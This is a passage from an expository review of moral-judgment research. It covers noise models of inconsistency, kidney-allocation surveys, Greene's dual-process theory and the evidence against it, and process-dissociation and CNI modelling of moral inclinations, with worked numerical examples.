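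Drift-diffusion models may also suit some moral questions better than others. *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* notes that researchers typically apply them to very fast choices. Ben spends twenty minutes on two patients. He may reread the files or change his approach halfway through, and the simple model includes neither.

### Frequent small errors and rare large ones

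When people answer with a number, the sizes of their errors may be evidence of how they reached the answer. Someone guessing the height of a tree will usually be a little off, while someone multiplying 12 by 15 will usually get exactly 180 but may occasionally write 1,800. The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed in the 1950s that intuition produces frequent but modest errors, and analysis produces occasional errors that can be large.

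Sundh, Collsiöö and colleagues (2020), in *Precise/not precise (PNP)*, turned Brunswik's idea into a model. Let g(x) be the answer that a person's method gives for the facts x. The person's actual answer is then

- g(x) exactly, with probability 1 − λ
- g(x) plus a random error from a bell curve, with probability λ

A low λ indicates analysis in Brunswik's sense, and a high λ indicates intuition. In one experiment, people estimated the areas of shapes. The median λ was .05 when they could calculate a triangle's area from its base and height, so a typical participant's answers were nearly all exact. The median was .92 when they had to judge the area of an irregular blob by eye.

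The model can also suggest that an answer psychologists usually call intuitive was calculated. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, although the right answer is 5 cents. In *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, Sundh, Millroth and colleagues (2025) point out that about 95% of people in two published experiments gave one of these two exact answers. If the wrong answer came from a rough estimate, the responses should be scattered around it, so Sundh and colleagues suggest that people who say 10 cents are also calculating, but with a simpler and mistaken method.

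None of the applications Sundh and colleagues describe involves moral judgment. In them, people judge areas, price lottery tickets, and make estimates from memory. A moral test would need questions with numerical answers, because a choice between two patients does not show how large an error was. For example, researchers could repeatedly ask Ana and Ben how many extra years of life should outweigh four extra years of waiting. Ana would probably say "more than two" nearly every time, but on rare occasions she would misread the question and give a very different answer. Ben's answers would probably be spread out.

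Even then, the model would measure precision rather than conscious thought. A gut reaction that never varies would count as analytic under Brunswik's definition, as would happen with horror at pushing the man off the footbridge if it were the same every time.

### Noise from sampling memories

Noise may also be a side effect of how people think. On this view, a person judges a case by recalling a few examples or considerations, and different ones can lead to different answers. Suppose 60% of the considerations Ben could recall favour Patient A. If he recalls one at random and follows it, he will choose A 60% of the time. Recalling more makes him more consistent, but only slowly. If he recalls three and goes with the majority, he will choose A about 65% of the time, and with eleven about 75%.

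Sanborn, who co-wrote the slider study, has developed this account with other colleagues. According to Sundh and colleagues' summary of that work, most of the noise in judgments of perception and preference may come from thinking, rather than from the senses or the movements people make to respond. Two features of the noise support this. Large deviations are more common than in a bell curve, and judgments resemble earlier ones even after a long gap. This resemblance would be expected if people search their memories by moving from one idea to related ones, but not if the noise came from random lapses, because each lapse would be independent of the last. Sanborn and colleagues suggest that such noise can be useful, since it leads people to explore possibilities they would otherwise miss.

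Their evidence does not concern moral judgments, but the account would explain why Ben can deliberate at length and still be inconsistent. If each session starts from a different memory, such as the cousin on dialysis, twenty minutes of thought may only bring up similar memories. Sampling would also fit drift-diffusion models, in which each recalled consideration could move the marker one step.

### When neither answer is a mistake

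Someone who considers two patients equally deserving may choose one this week and the other the next without making any error. A survey that requires a choice will record a contradiction even though the person's view hasn't changed. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people are undecided only when they consider the patients equally deserving. The researchers asked two groups the same fifteen questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient, while the other 62 people could also choose to flip a coin.

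Participants who had to choose between two patients gave 83% of their votes to the more popular patient in each pair. Participants who could also choose to flip a coin cast 581 votes for the more popular patients, 74 for the less popular ones and 275 for the coin. If choosing the coin meant indifference, splitting those votes evenly should reproduce the first group's 83%, but it gives only 77%. Leaving them out gives 89%. For the two groups to match, about 71% of the people who chose the coin would have had to pick the more popular patient when forced to choose. Most of them probably leaned one way but did not want to act on it.

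In one pair of patients, the only difference was that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. According to McElfresh and colleagues, people overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most preferred to flip a coin when that was an option. Their forced choices might be very consistent over time but would still give a misleading picture of what they think is fair. Conversely, people who are truly indifferent can look noisy.

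In a larger survey, the researchers compared several explanations of indecision. They gave the coin flip its own score and added random noise to the score of each response, as in the Bradley-Terry model. In one version, people flip a coin when the patients are too similar, and in another, when both patients have a strong claim. Among the 106 people who chose the coin at least once, the first explanation fit best for 27% and the second for 21%. A neural network, which predicts choices without explaining them, fit best for another 28%. These shares are rough because each person's model was fitted to only twenty answers, but they suggest that people refuse to choose for different reasons, not only because the patients are too similar.

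### Consistency across different questions

If people answered moral questions mostly at random, their answers to different questions would often conflict. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues looked for such conflicts in the answers of 1,745 American adults (*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, 2022). Participants read about a country that is certain to win a war and can end it sooner by bombing enemy civilians. Killing more civilians saves more soldiers on both sides. Participants chose how many civilians the country should sacrifice in each of 21 scenarios, which varied the number of soldiers at risk and the number saved per civilian killed. They then answered all 21 again after a change to the story, such as making the soldiers volunteers instead of conscripts.

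The researchers counted violations of a principle from economics called the generalized axiom of revealed preference. It requires a person's choices to fit a single ranking of outcomes, assuming that it is better to save more people in either group. Suppose that in one scenario someone spares two million civilians and saves two million soldiers, instead of sacrificing all the civilians to save six million soldiers. In another, they sacrifice all the civilians to save five million soldiers, instead of sparing two million civilians and saving 2.5 million soldiers. The first choice ranks saving two million of each above saving six million soldiers, and therefore above saving five million. The second choice implies the reverse, because it ranks saving five million soldiers above an outcome that is better than saving two million of each.

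The 21 scenarios allowed up to 152 violations. To judge how many to expect, Guzmán and colleagues simulated people who made different kinds of random choice. These are the results for the version in which neither the civilians nor the soldiers had wanted the war:

| | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who made compromises | 59% | 92% | 0 |
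| Simulated: entirely random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated: each answer copied from a random participant | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: consistent answers, with one changed at random | 39% | 76% | 1 |

The second row is the most informative. People who always spare every civilian, or always save every soldier, cannot violate the principle, so their perfect scores are weak evidence of how well they weigh lives. But 71% of participants chose a compromise at least once, and these people also did far better than chance, with fewer violations than simulated people who made a single random mistake. Their answers also changed sensibly with the story. For example, participants were generally willing to sacrifice more civilians when the civilians had supported the war.

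Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people have an unconscious system for weighing moral values against one another. They argue that no inflexible rule could produce such consistent compromises, and that a person reasoning consciously would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons. However, the simple rule of always sparing half the civilians would also produce consistent compromises. Following it saves half the soldiers too, and always gives the largest possible product of civilians spared and soldiers saved. The choices therefore fit a single ranking, with no violations except any caused by rounding to whole millions. A person could follow this rule consciously without remembering any earlier answer.

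Not everyone can have followed such a rule, because participants on average saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But the average does not show how many individuals did. This also matters for a dispute with the psychologist Joshua Greene, who holds that moral judgments come from a mixture of automatic emotion and controlled reasoning. Greene replied that his theory allows for compromises, and Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered in *Reply to Greene* that it cannot explain mutually consistent ones. That answer is less convincing if people can produce such compromises by consciously using a simple rule.

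The test can also miss a good deal of noise. In the simulation, 39% of people with one random answer still had no violations, and someone who wavered between neighbouring options might often go undetected. Participants gave all their answers in one online session of about fifteen minutes, on a single invented dilemma, so they could have remembered how they answered similar scenarios. The results therefore do not conflict with the evidence that people contradict themselves a week later. Guzmán and colleagues propose that the mind builds a temporary ranking for each situation and then discards it. If it builds a slightly different one the next time, a person could be consistent within each session but contradict themselves between sessions.

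## Do moral judgments come from two different kinds of process?

Joshua Greene's dual-process theory is the best-known attempt to divide moral judgment into an intuitive part and a deliberative part. Greene and his colleagues developed it from 2001 onwards to explain why most people would turn the trolley at the switch but would not push the man off the footbridge. The original theory implies that researchers can tell from someone's answer to a sacrificial dilemma how they reached it. Most of the evidence now suggests that they cannot, although parts of the theory are still defensible.

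### What the theory claims

On Greene's account, the thought of pushing the man sets off a strong negative emotion that leads people to judge the act wrong, while the thought of flipping the switch sets off a weaker emotion or none. In both cases people can also reason that five deaths are worse than one. They follow this reasoning more often in the switch case because the emotion against it is weaker or absent. The lecture notes *Mixed Evidence for a Dual-Process Theory of Ethical Cognition* quote Greene's 2015 summary, which associates utilitarian judgment with controlled cognition and deontological judgment with automatic emotional responses. Automatic processes are fast, effortless and unconscious, while controlled processes are slower and take conscious effort.

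The summary combines several claims, and Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, shows that some of them could be true without the others:

- Two different processes contribute to moral judgments and can conflict.
- One process is automatic and the other is controlled.
- The automatic process is emotional and the controlled process is not.
- The automatic process produces deontological judgments.
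- The controlled process produces utilitarian judgments.

Automatic processes aren't always emotional. People notice a grammatical mistake automatically, but usually without emotion. Emotion can also follow deliberation, as when someone feels torn between two options only after thinking hard about both. Raia (2025), in *Controlled and Automatic Processes in Moral Decision-Making*, points out that moods are emotional and affect moral decisions, but are not intuitions. And even if deontological judgments are automatic, utilitarian judgments might be automatic too.

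Kahane distinguishes a modest version of the theory, which covers only trolley-style cases, from a grand version about moral judgment in general. Nearly all the evidence concerns the modest version. Greene has also used the theory to argue that deontological intuitions deserve less trust, but that argument depends on ethical premises as well as psychological ones.

### Cushman's version

In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed that the two processes differ in what they evaluate. The first gives a value directly to an action, based on the rewards and punishments that have followed such actions. The second predicts the outcomes of an action and evaluates those. Researchers who study learning call the first process model-free and the second model-based, because the second needs a model of what causes what.

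A simple model-free rule adjusts the value V of an action after each experience:

new V = old V + α × (r − old V)

Here r is the reward or punishment, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the person learns. Suppose pushing people starts with a value of 0, α is 0.2, and a child receives five scoldings for pushing, each worth −10. The value of pushing falls to −2 after the first scolding and about −6.7 after the fifth. The child has never been scolded for flipping switches, so the value of flipping switches stays at 0.

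If each life counts as 1, the model-based process gives both trolley sacrifices a value of +4, for five lives saved and one lost. Someone who adds this to the value from the other process will score the switch at +4 and the push at −2.7, so they will flip the switch but refuse to push, though they would push to save fifty people. The numbers are invented, but they show how a person could treat the two cases differently without having thought about why.

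In Cushman's version, the division is between two processes that both involve feeling in some sense, rather than between emotion and reason, because the five deaths matter only to someone who cares about them. His version also explains why an aversion to pushing might persist when pushing would do good, since the stored value reflects past cases rather than the current one.

Quinlan and Cohen (2025) object in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that such accounts do not specify when each process is active or how the two interact. In the example, adding the values was an arbitrary choice. If the model-free value acted as a veto instead, the person would refuse to push no matter how many lives were at stake.

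### Brain imaging

In 2001 Greene and four colleagues scanned people with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, while they judged a range of dilemmas. The researchers called cases like the footbridge "personal" and cases like the switch "impersonal". Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that researchers then associated with emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate. Impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in areas associated with working memory, which holds information in mind during a task.

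These results compare dilemmas rather than the answers people gave to them, so, as Quinlan and Cohen point out, the results do not show that accepting a sacrifice involves different brain areas from refusing one. The dilemmas also differed in many ways besides how emotional they were.

A second study, in 2004, did compare brain activity between different answers. It focused on difficult personal dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby to save a group of townspeople. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which researchers associate with abstract reasoning and self-control, was more active when people accepted the killing than when they rejected it. The anterior cingulate cortex was more active in difficult dilemmas than in easy ones, which Greene's group took as a sign of conflict between two processes.

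The study did not report a matching increase in activity in areas associated with emotion when people refused. One such area was more active when they accepted. Greene and colleagues acknowledged that this challenged an "overly simple" view in which cognition produces all the utilitarian judgments and emotion produces all the others.

A more general difficulty is that the same brain area can take part in many mental processes. Suppose an area is active in 80% of tasks that involve emotion and in 60% of tasks that do not. If the initial probability that a task involves emotion is 50%, activity in that area raises it only to 57% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6)). The areas that Greene's group associated with emotion belong to what is now called the default mode network. In 2018 Sormaz and colleagues linked activity in this network to how much detail people were holding in mind, not to the emotional tone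 of their thoughts. Raia makes a similar argument about the amygdala, which researchers once considered the seat of fear and now also connect with attention.

### Response times

People in the 2001 study were especially slow when they approved of a personal sacrifice. Greene and colleagues compared this to the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. If the word "red" appears in blue ink, the urge to read it slows the answer. They suggested that people who approved of pushing the man similarly had to overcome an emotional urge to refuse.

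In 2009 McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data one dilemma at a time. They found that the predicted pattern disappeared when they removed a small number of dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of participants had approved of the act.

An invented example shows how a few lopsided dilemmas could make a comparison of average response times misleading. Suppose people take six seconds over each of ten hard dilemmas, whatever they answer, and approve of the proposed action half the time. In ten easy dilemmas, they always refuse, and take two seconds each. Approvals average six seconds because they all come from the hard dilemmas. Refusals average only 3.3 seconds because two-thirds of them come from the easy ones. Approving seems slower overall, although it is no slower than refusing in any single dilemma.

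Greene (2009) agreed that McGuire and colleagues had overturned his group's interpretation of the response times. But he argued that the theory still had support, and accused them of overlooking or dismissing newer evidence from behaviour, brain imaging and patients.

Later studies of response times have given the theory little support. In 2017 Baron and Gürçay combined the results of many experiments and found no convincing evidence of a fast deontological response that slower reasoning sometimes overrides. From their own experiments, they concluded that both answers are usually available from the start and compete. This fits drift-diffusion models, in which people respond slowly when the options seem close, whichever they choose.

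### Distracting and hurrying people

If utilitarian judgments depend on controlled reasoning, distracting people should interfere with those judgments but not with deontological ones. In 2008 Greene and colleagues tested this on 82 students, who read dilemmas on a screen while a stream of digits scrolled past underneath. Under "cognitive load", they also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. The load slowed utilitarian judgments but not deontological ones.

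The distraction did not make utilitarian judgments less common, however. The students may have taken longer so that they could finish the same reasoning. If so, the distraction only delayed their deliberation, and we cannot tell from the experiment how they would have answered without deliberating. A replication with 85 people did not find the slowing. In experiments with more than 1,400 people, Tinghög and colleagues found that neither load nor time pressure changed how often people accepted a sacrifice.

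Other experiments did find changes, though they are not always easy to interpret. In 2014 Trémolière and Bonnefon reported that load made people less willing to kill one person to save five, but not when the killing would save 500. The result for five lives seems to support Greene. But Gawronski and Beer pointed out that the number of lives at stake affected answers only when people were under load or short of time. If deliberation makes people care about consequences, the number should have mattered most when they could think freely.

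Rehren's meta-analysis combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. The studies put people under cognitive load or time limits, tired or stressed them beforehand, or encouraged them to reflect or to trust their first reaction. On average, conditions that favoured deliberation increased utilitarian judgments by 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). If half of people would otherwise accept a sacrifice, an effect of this size would raise that share to about 52 or 53%. Studies that used only personal dilemmas, which Greene's group had recommended for testing the theory, gave a smaller estimate of 0.03.

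The published studies probably exaggerate the effect. Rehren found signs that small studies were less likely to be published if their results went against the theory. One standard correction for this reduced the average effect to −0.02. Another gave −0.11, but that one tends to overcorrect.

Some of the experiments may have failed to change how much people deliberated. In studies that checked for this change and reported finding it, the average effect was 0.11, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.21. Deliberation may therefore make people slightly more willing to accept a sacrifice. But even an effect of 0.21 would raise acceptance by less than ten percentage points, which is far too little if utilitarian judgments normally come from deliberation.

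### Patients with brain damage

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, tends to weaken social emotions. In 2007 Koenigs and colleagues gave six patients with such damage a set of dilemmas adapted from Greene's. In the difficult personal dilemmas, the patients accepted the sacrifice more often than healthy people or people with damage elsewhere in the brain did.

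Greene (2023), in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, considers this some of the most dramatic evidence for the theory. He cites three more studies of such patients with similar results. He also cites studies in which damage to the hippocampus or one part of the amygdala made people refuse sacrifices more often, though he notes a conflicting result for the hippocampus. Unlike brain scans, studies of brain damage can show that an area affects moral judgments, not just that it is active while people make them.

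The patients give less support to the claim that utilitarian judgments require controlled reasoning. Moll and de Oliveira-Souza pointed out in 2007 that the patients' damage included a frontal area that Greene's group had associated with utilitarian judgment. If the reasoning took place there, the patients should have accepted fewer sacrifices. Greene replied that, without the emotion, the patients had no conflict to resolve and could reason with an undamaged area nearby. That is possible, but Moll and de Oliveira-Souza saw no evidence for it in the earlier scans. Kahane adds that in another study such patients made utilitarian judgments faster than healthy people did. Accepting the sacrifice does not seem to take much effort, at least for these patients.

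Kahane and Shackel showed Koenigs and colleagues' dilemmas to five professional philosophers, who judged that fewer than half offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

A single process could also explain why damage to different brain areas has opposite effects. Accepting and refusing are two ends of one scale, so any injury that affects the answers must push them one way or the other. In a drift-diffusion model with a single process, one injury might move the starting point towards acting and another towards doing nothing. Ruling this out would require separate measures of how much people care about outcomes and how strongly they object to the act.

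### A hurried answer, then a considered one

*The intuitive greater good* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) tested more directly whether people reach utilitarian judgments by overriding an intuition. In its four studies, participants answered each dilemma twice. They first gave the answer that came to mind, against a deadline and while doing a second task, such as remembering a pattern of dots. They then saw the dilemma again and could think about it for as long as they liked. If people reach utilitarian judgments by overriding an intuition, those who end up accepting the sacrifice should usually begin by refusing it.

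Quinlan and Cohen give approximate figures for three of the four possible patterns, and the last row of this table is what remains:

| Hurried answer | Considered answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 74% |
| Refuse | Accept | 11% |
| Refuse | Refuse | 10% |
| Accept | Refuse | 5% |

In 87.5% of the cases that ended in acceptance, the first response was also acceptance. Most people who made a utilitarian judgment had therefore made it before they had much chance to deliberate.

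Some of the results in the table do fit Greene's theory. When people changed their answers, they usually moved from refusal to acceptance, as the theory predicts. About half of the initial refusals became acceptances (11 out of 21), while only about 6% of the initial acceptances became refusals (5 out of 79).

But hurried answers are likely to be noisy, and noise can look like correction. If nobody changed their view but people guessed at random in 26% of their hurried answers, those who favoured the sacrifice would initially refuse it 13% of the time, which matches the observed share (11 out of 85). Guessing at this rate would produce only about 2% in the bottom row instead of 5%, so it cannot be the full explanation, but it could account for nearly all the apparent corrections of deontological intuitions.

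The sacrifices in these studies must also have been easier to accept than the one in the footbridge dilemma. People accepted them in about 85% of their considered answers, whereas only a minority approve of pushing the man. The studies show that utilitarian judgments are often intuitive, but people who approve of pushing may still have to overcome an intuition against it.

### Two intuitions

In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023), De Neys rejects the assumption that some answers require deliberation and cannot be reached by intuition, which he calls exclusivity. He cites experiments that compare ordinary sacrificial dilemmas with cases in which someone would have to kill five people to save one, which nobody has a reason to do. People who refuse the ordinary sacrifice tend to be slower and less confident than when they refuse to kill the five, even under cognitive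 load. They therefore seem to register the number of lives at stake without deliberating about it.

De Neys also argues that exclusivity makes it hard to explain why anyone starts to deliberate. On a common view, people deliberate when their intuition conflicts with the answer that deliberation would give. But they can't know that answer until they have deliberated. They could avoid the problem by deliberating all the time, but then intuition would save them no effort.

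His solution is that people can have two conflicting intuitions from the start. They deliberate when the intuitions are about equally strong, and stop when one is clearly stronger. If so, Ben would think longest about the pairs of patients he judges least consistently. The closeness of the choice would cause both the thinking and the noise, but an observer might conclude that the thinking causes the noise.

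Stanovich and Toplak replied to De Neys that most theorists of reasoning had given up exclusivity two decades earlier, because practice can make effortful thinking automatic. But they were discussing research on reasoning, not moral psychology. De Neys accepts that experiments can never fully disprove exclusivity. No agreed time limit or level of distraction rules out deliberation, so a defender can always say that people managed to deliberate a little. Sherman and Klein criticize De Neys's own model for a similar reason, because he could reclassify any apparent deliberation as a fast intuition.

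In his 2023 response to De Neys, Greene concedes that neither kind of moral judgment is reliably faster. He agrees that both answers come to mind quickly, and that people may then need to think further to choose between them. He still maintains that different processes produce them. In his revised view, refusing to push comes from a feeling that the act is wrong. This feeling depends partly on whether the harm involves pushing someone or flipping a switch, although people are unaware of this influence and find it hard to justify. Accepting the sacrifice comes from an explicit understanding of its harms and benefits, which can be quick when the choice is between five lives and one.

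Greene now bases this distinction mainly on evidence from patients with brain damage and on Cushman's two kinds of learning. The original theory made a prediction about speed that turned out to be wrong. The revised theory fits the evidence better but makes fewer predictions.

### Utilitarian or just counterintuitive?

Kahane's main objection would apply even if the early results had held up. In the footbridge case, the utilitarian answer is also the one that most people find counterintuitive. Any difference between people who accept and people who refuse might therefore come from going against a common intuition, whatever its content. To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases in which the deontological answer is the counterintuitive one. Kant's view that it is wrong to lie even to prevent a murder provides an example:

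| | Intuitive to most people | Counterintuitive to most people |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Lying to prevent a murder | Pushing the man off the footbridge |
| Deontological | Refusing to push the man | Refusing to lie, even to prevent a murder |

Kahane and colleagues used dilemmas of both kinds in an imaging study. They first asked 18 people for their unreflective judgments, and classified an answer as intuitive if at least 13 of them gave it. This test is fairly lenient, since a dilemma that divided the public evenly would pass it about 10% of the time by chance. A separate group then judged the dilemmas in a scanner. Brain activity depended almost entirely on whether a judgment was intuitive, and hardly at all on whether it was utilitarian. Judgments in favor of pushing the man and of refusing to lie produced very similar patterns.

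The study gives only limited support to Kahane's own proposal that counterintuitive judgments of any kind tend to involve controlled processing. People rated these judgments as more difficult but did not take longer over them. They also showed no extra activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, even in the comparison closest to Greene's from 2004. They did show extra activity in an area that other researchers have linked to emotional conflict and guilt.

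Kahane also doubts that people who would push the man are reasoning as utilitarians. The effort behind their judgment cannot lie in working out that five is more than one, because people who refuse know this too. When surveys let people choose between "permissible" and "required", those who approve of pushing nearly always choose "permissible", although a strict utilitarian would have to choose "required".

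Kahane suggests that these people feel both a duty to save lives and a duty not to kill, and decide that in this case the duty to save lives is stronger. Weighing duties this way is typical of deontological ethics. Two people could hold the same principles and still give opposite answers if one thinks five lives are enough to justify a killing and the other would require fifty. Kahane's account would also explain why people who accept a sacrifice often feel guilty about it. He acknowledges, however, that researchers had not yet studied this kind of weighing directly.

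### Reading the process from the answer

To infer from someone's answer which process produced it, Quinlan and Cohen argue, researchers have to make three assumptions:

- People judge these dilemmas only by utilitarian or deontological reasoning.
- Each kind of reasoning always favours the same answer.
- Nobody makes mistakes in carrying it out.

They acknowledge that Greene and others describe the processes more flexibly than this. But they object that researchers still need the assumptions whenever they label an answer "utilitarian" and treat the label as evidence of how the person was thinking.

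The assumption about mistakes is especially doubtful, given that 14% of people switch sides on a typical dilemma within a week. Even a little noise can make a rare answer a poor guide to how someone reasoned. Suppose 5% of people judge the footbridge case by utilitarian reasoning and the rest by deontological reasoning, and that everyone mistakenly gives the opposite answer 5% of the time. About 9.5% of people will then approve of pushing the man, and half of them will be deontological reasoners who answered by mistake. If a researcher scanned the brains of everyone who approved, only half of those people would have reasoned as utilitarians.

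Quinlan and Cohen prefer a single-process account, Cohen's drift-diffusion model, in which people compare the value of the lives on each side. They use it to reinterpret a 2018 experiment by Bostyn and colleagues. Participants faced two cages connected to an electroshock machine, and learned that five mice would receive a painful but harmless shock unless they pressed a button to shock one mouse instead. Only 16% let the five mice be shocked, compared with 34% of people who read about the situation and said what they would do. Bostyn and colleagues described pressing the button as a consequentialist decision. Quinlan and Cohen reply that being in the room may simply have weakened a bias towards doing nothing.

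They explain the footbridge case in the same way, by a stronger bias towards inaction. But this doesn't explain why pushing a man would produce a stronger bias than flipping a switch. The cause might be the aversion that Greene describes. If so, the two theories are more similar than they seem, and the main difference is whether an emotion that biases a decision counts as a separate process.

Quinlan and Cohen also argue both that the evidence contradicts the dual-process theory and that no evidence could falsify it. These criticisms apply to different versions of the theory. The original made predictions about speed and distraction, most of which failed, while later versions are harder to test. Greene's current version still makes some predictions that could prove false. If a large study found that patients with ventromedial damage judged the footbridge case like everyone else, that would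 be strong evidence against it.

### Which claims survive

The idea that people start with a deontological intuition and reach utilitarian judgments only by slowly correcting it has failed, and Greene no longer defends it. Deliberation may still favour utilitarian judgments in sacrificial dilemmas, but any effect is small. There is hardly any evidence for the broader theory that deontological judgments generally come from intuition and utilitarian ones from deliberation, and lying to prevent a murder is a clear exception.

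The best-supported claim is that people respond to how a harm comes about as well as to how many people it affects, and that emotion contributes to their reluctance to cause harm. Cushman's two kinds of learning would explain this, but so might a single process that takes both considerations into account.

Someone modeling a person's considered morality therefore can't reliably tell from the content or speed of an answer whether deliberation produced it. Ana's rule of giving the kidney to the patient who would gain more years looks utilitarian, and she worked it out by careful thought, but after a few weeks on the committee she may apply it without thinking.

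## Can the two inclinations be measured separately?

A single answer to a trolley case cannot show whether someone cares a lot about outcomes, cares little about causing harm, or simply prefers to act. Since 2013, psychologists have tried to separate these influences by varying the dilemmas and recording how people's answers change. Their methods do separate them, but the scores also depend on how randomly people answer, so they are a poor measure of deliberation.

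In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) use psychopathy, a set of traits that includes callousness and a lack of remorse, to illustrate the problem. People who score high on it are more willing to sacrifice one person to save others. They may care more than most people about saving lives, but they probably care less about killing. Similarly, someone who refuses to push the man off the footbridge may object to killing, or may be reluctant to intervene in anything. Suppose instead that the man is already falling, his body would stop the trolley, and a bystander could save him by grabbing his arm. Someone who is reluctant to intervene will do nothing in either case, while someone who wants to protect the man will grab his arm.

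Asking more trolley-type questions doesn't solve the problem. Laakasuo and Sundvall (2016), in *Are Utilitarian/Deontological Preferences Unidimensional?*, gave twelve sacrificial dilemmas to several groups of people and found that a single scale from deontological to utilitarian described the answers well. But a stronger concern for outcomes and a weaker objection to harm would both make people more willing to accept the sacrifice in these dilemmas, so the answers could fit a single scale even if the two inclinations are separate.

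### Process dissociation

In 2013 Conway and Gawronski applied process dissociation, a method from memory research, to moral dilemmas. It compares cases in which two inclinations, here a concern for outcomes and an objection to causing harm, favour the same answer with cases in which they conflict. In an incongruent dilemma, causing harm leads to a better outcome, as when smothering a crying baby would save a group of people from being killed by soldiers. In a congruent dilemma, the harm doesn't improve the outcome. For example, if the soldiers only want to steal some food, both inclinations favour sparing the baby.

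The method assumes that each answer arises in one of three ways. With probability U, a concern for outcomes decides it, and the person accepts the harm only in incongruent dilemmas. If that doesn't happen, an objection to harm decides the answer with probability D, and the person rejects the harm in both kinds of dilemma. Otherwise the person accepts the harm in both. This gives two equations:

P(reject harm, congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

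P(reject harm, incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second from the first gives U, and D then follows from the second:

U = P(reject harm, congruent) − P(reject harm, incongruent)

D = P(reject harm, incongruent) / (1 − U)

Suppose Carla rejects the harm in 85% of congruent dilemmas and 45% of incongruent ones. Her U is .40 and her D is .75 (.45 / .60). Dan also rejects the harm in 45% of incongruent dilemmas, but in only 55% of congruent ones, so his U is .10 and his D is .50. A study that used only incongruent, trolley-style dilemmas would find no difference between them.

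### What random answers do to the scores

Suppose Carla keeps the same values but answers a fifth of the dilemmas by coin flip. She rejects the harm in 78% of congruent dilemmas (.8 × .85 + .2 × .5) and 46% of incongruent ones. Her U falls from .40 to .32 and her D from .75 to .68. A researcher who saw only these scores might conclude that she had come to care less about both outcomes and harm.

Replacing a share of answers with coin flips always reduces U by that same proportion. Coin flips pull D towards .50, so they lower a D above .50 and raise one below it. If Carla's D had been .20, they would have raised it to .29.

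A fifth is a high rate. Carla's scores would barely change at the 2% rate estimated earlier for pure lapses in the kidney studies. Most noise seems to occur in hard cases, which here are mainly the incongruent ones. If she flipped coins only in the incongruent cases, her U would be .39 and her D would still be about .75. The distortion is therefore worst when people answer carelessly throughout, as some participants in paid online surveys do.

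The scores also don't show whether a person answers inconsistently or consistently judges some dilemmas differently from others. Carla might reject 45% of incongruent dilemmas because she always rejects the same ones, or because she wavers on all of them. Researchers would have to repeat the dilemmas to find out. Each score is also based on few answers. *The impact of adolescent clinical depression and depressive symptoms on moral thinking* describes a typical set of ten dilemmas of each kind, in which one changed answer moves a person's U by .10.

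Cohen and Ahn, who published a drift-diffusion model in 2016, objected that process dissociation treats each inclination as free of error, so that a concern for outcomes, once active, always produces the matching answer. In *Norm conflicts and morality*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) raise a similar objection to the model that followed process dissociation.

### Adding a preference for inaction

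In process dissociation, rejecting the harm always means doing nothing, so D combines an objection to harm with a general reluctance to act. In 2017 Gawronski and colleagues introduced the CNI model to separate the two. Its parameters are sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N), and a general preference for inaction over action (I).

The model needs four versions of each dilemma. In one example, the participant plays a hospital director, and a student with an immune deficiency has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, the director can stop the virus from spreading by giving the student a drug that will kill her, but the norm is against killing her. In the other two, she will die unless the director sends her home for treatment, which risks spreading the virus, and the norm is in favour of saving her. Within each pair, the virus kills children and old people in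 one version and only causes stomach cramps in the other.

The model is a processing tree, in which each answer results from up to three steps taken in order. With probability C, consequences decide the answer. If they don't, the norm decides it with probability N. If neither does, the person does nothing with probability I and otherwise acts. Adding the probabilities of the branches that lead to action gives the formulas below, where L is (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). The last column assumes that C is .30, N is .50 and I is .60.

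| Possible action | Virus | Consequences favour | Norm favours | Probability of acting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the fatal drug | Deadly | Acting | Not acting | C + L | 44% |
| Give the fatal drug | Cramps | Not acting | Not acting | L | 14% |
| Send the student home | Cramps | Acting | Acting | C + (1 − C)N + L | 79% |
| Send the student home | Deadly | Not acting | Acting | (1 − C)N + L | 49% |

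Researchers observe how often people act in each version and find the values of C, N and I that best reproduce those rates.

The order of the branches is arbitrary. If norms came first, an N of .35 and a C of .46 would produce the same percentages. This person seems to care more about norms in the standard order, but more about consequences in the other. So the two scores can't show which matters more to someone. Comparisons between groups are safer, since Gawronski and Ng report that all the results of the 2017 paper held up when researchers reversed the order. *CAN Algorithm* instead proposes using simple differences in how often people act, which don't depend on an order. In the example, these differences are .30 for consequences and .35 for norms.

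Random answers affect the CNI model much as they affect process dissociation. They are indistinguishable from answers on the last branch, where neither consequences nor norms influence the response. If the person in the table answered a fifth of the questions by coin flip, C would fall to .24, N to .37 and I to .56.

The last branch can be very large. For all participants together, *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction* reports values of .12 for C, .25 for N and .45 for I. These values imply that about 66% of the answers (.88 × .75) depended on neither consequences nor norms, and that those answers divided almost evenly between action and inaction. Widespread guessing would produce this pattern, but so would consistent judgments based on something the researchers had not varied.

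### Psychopathy and carelessness

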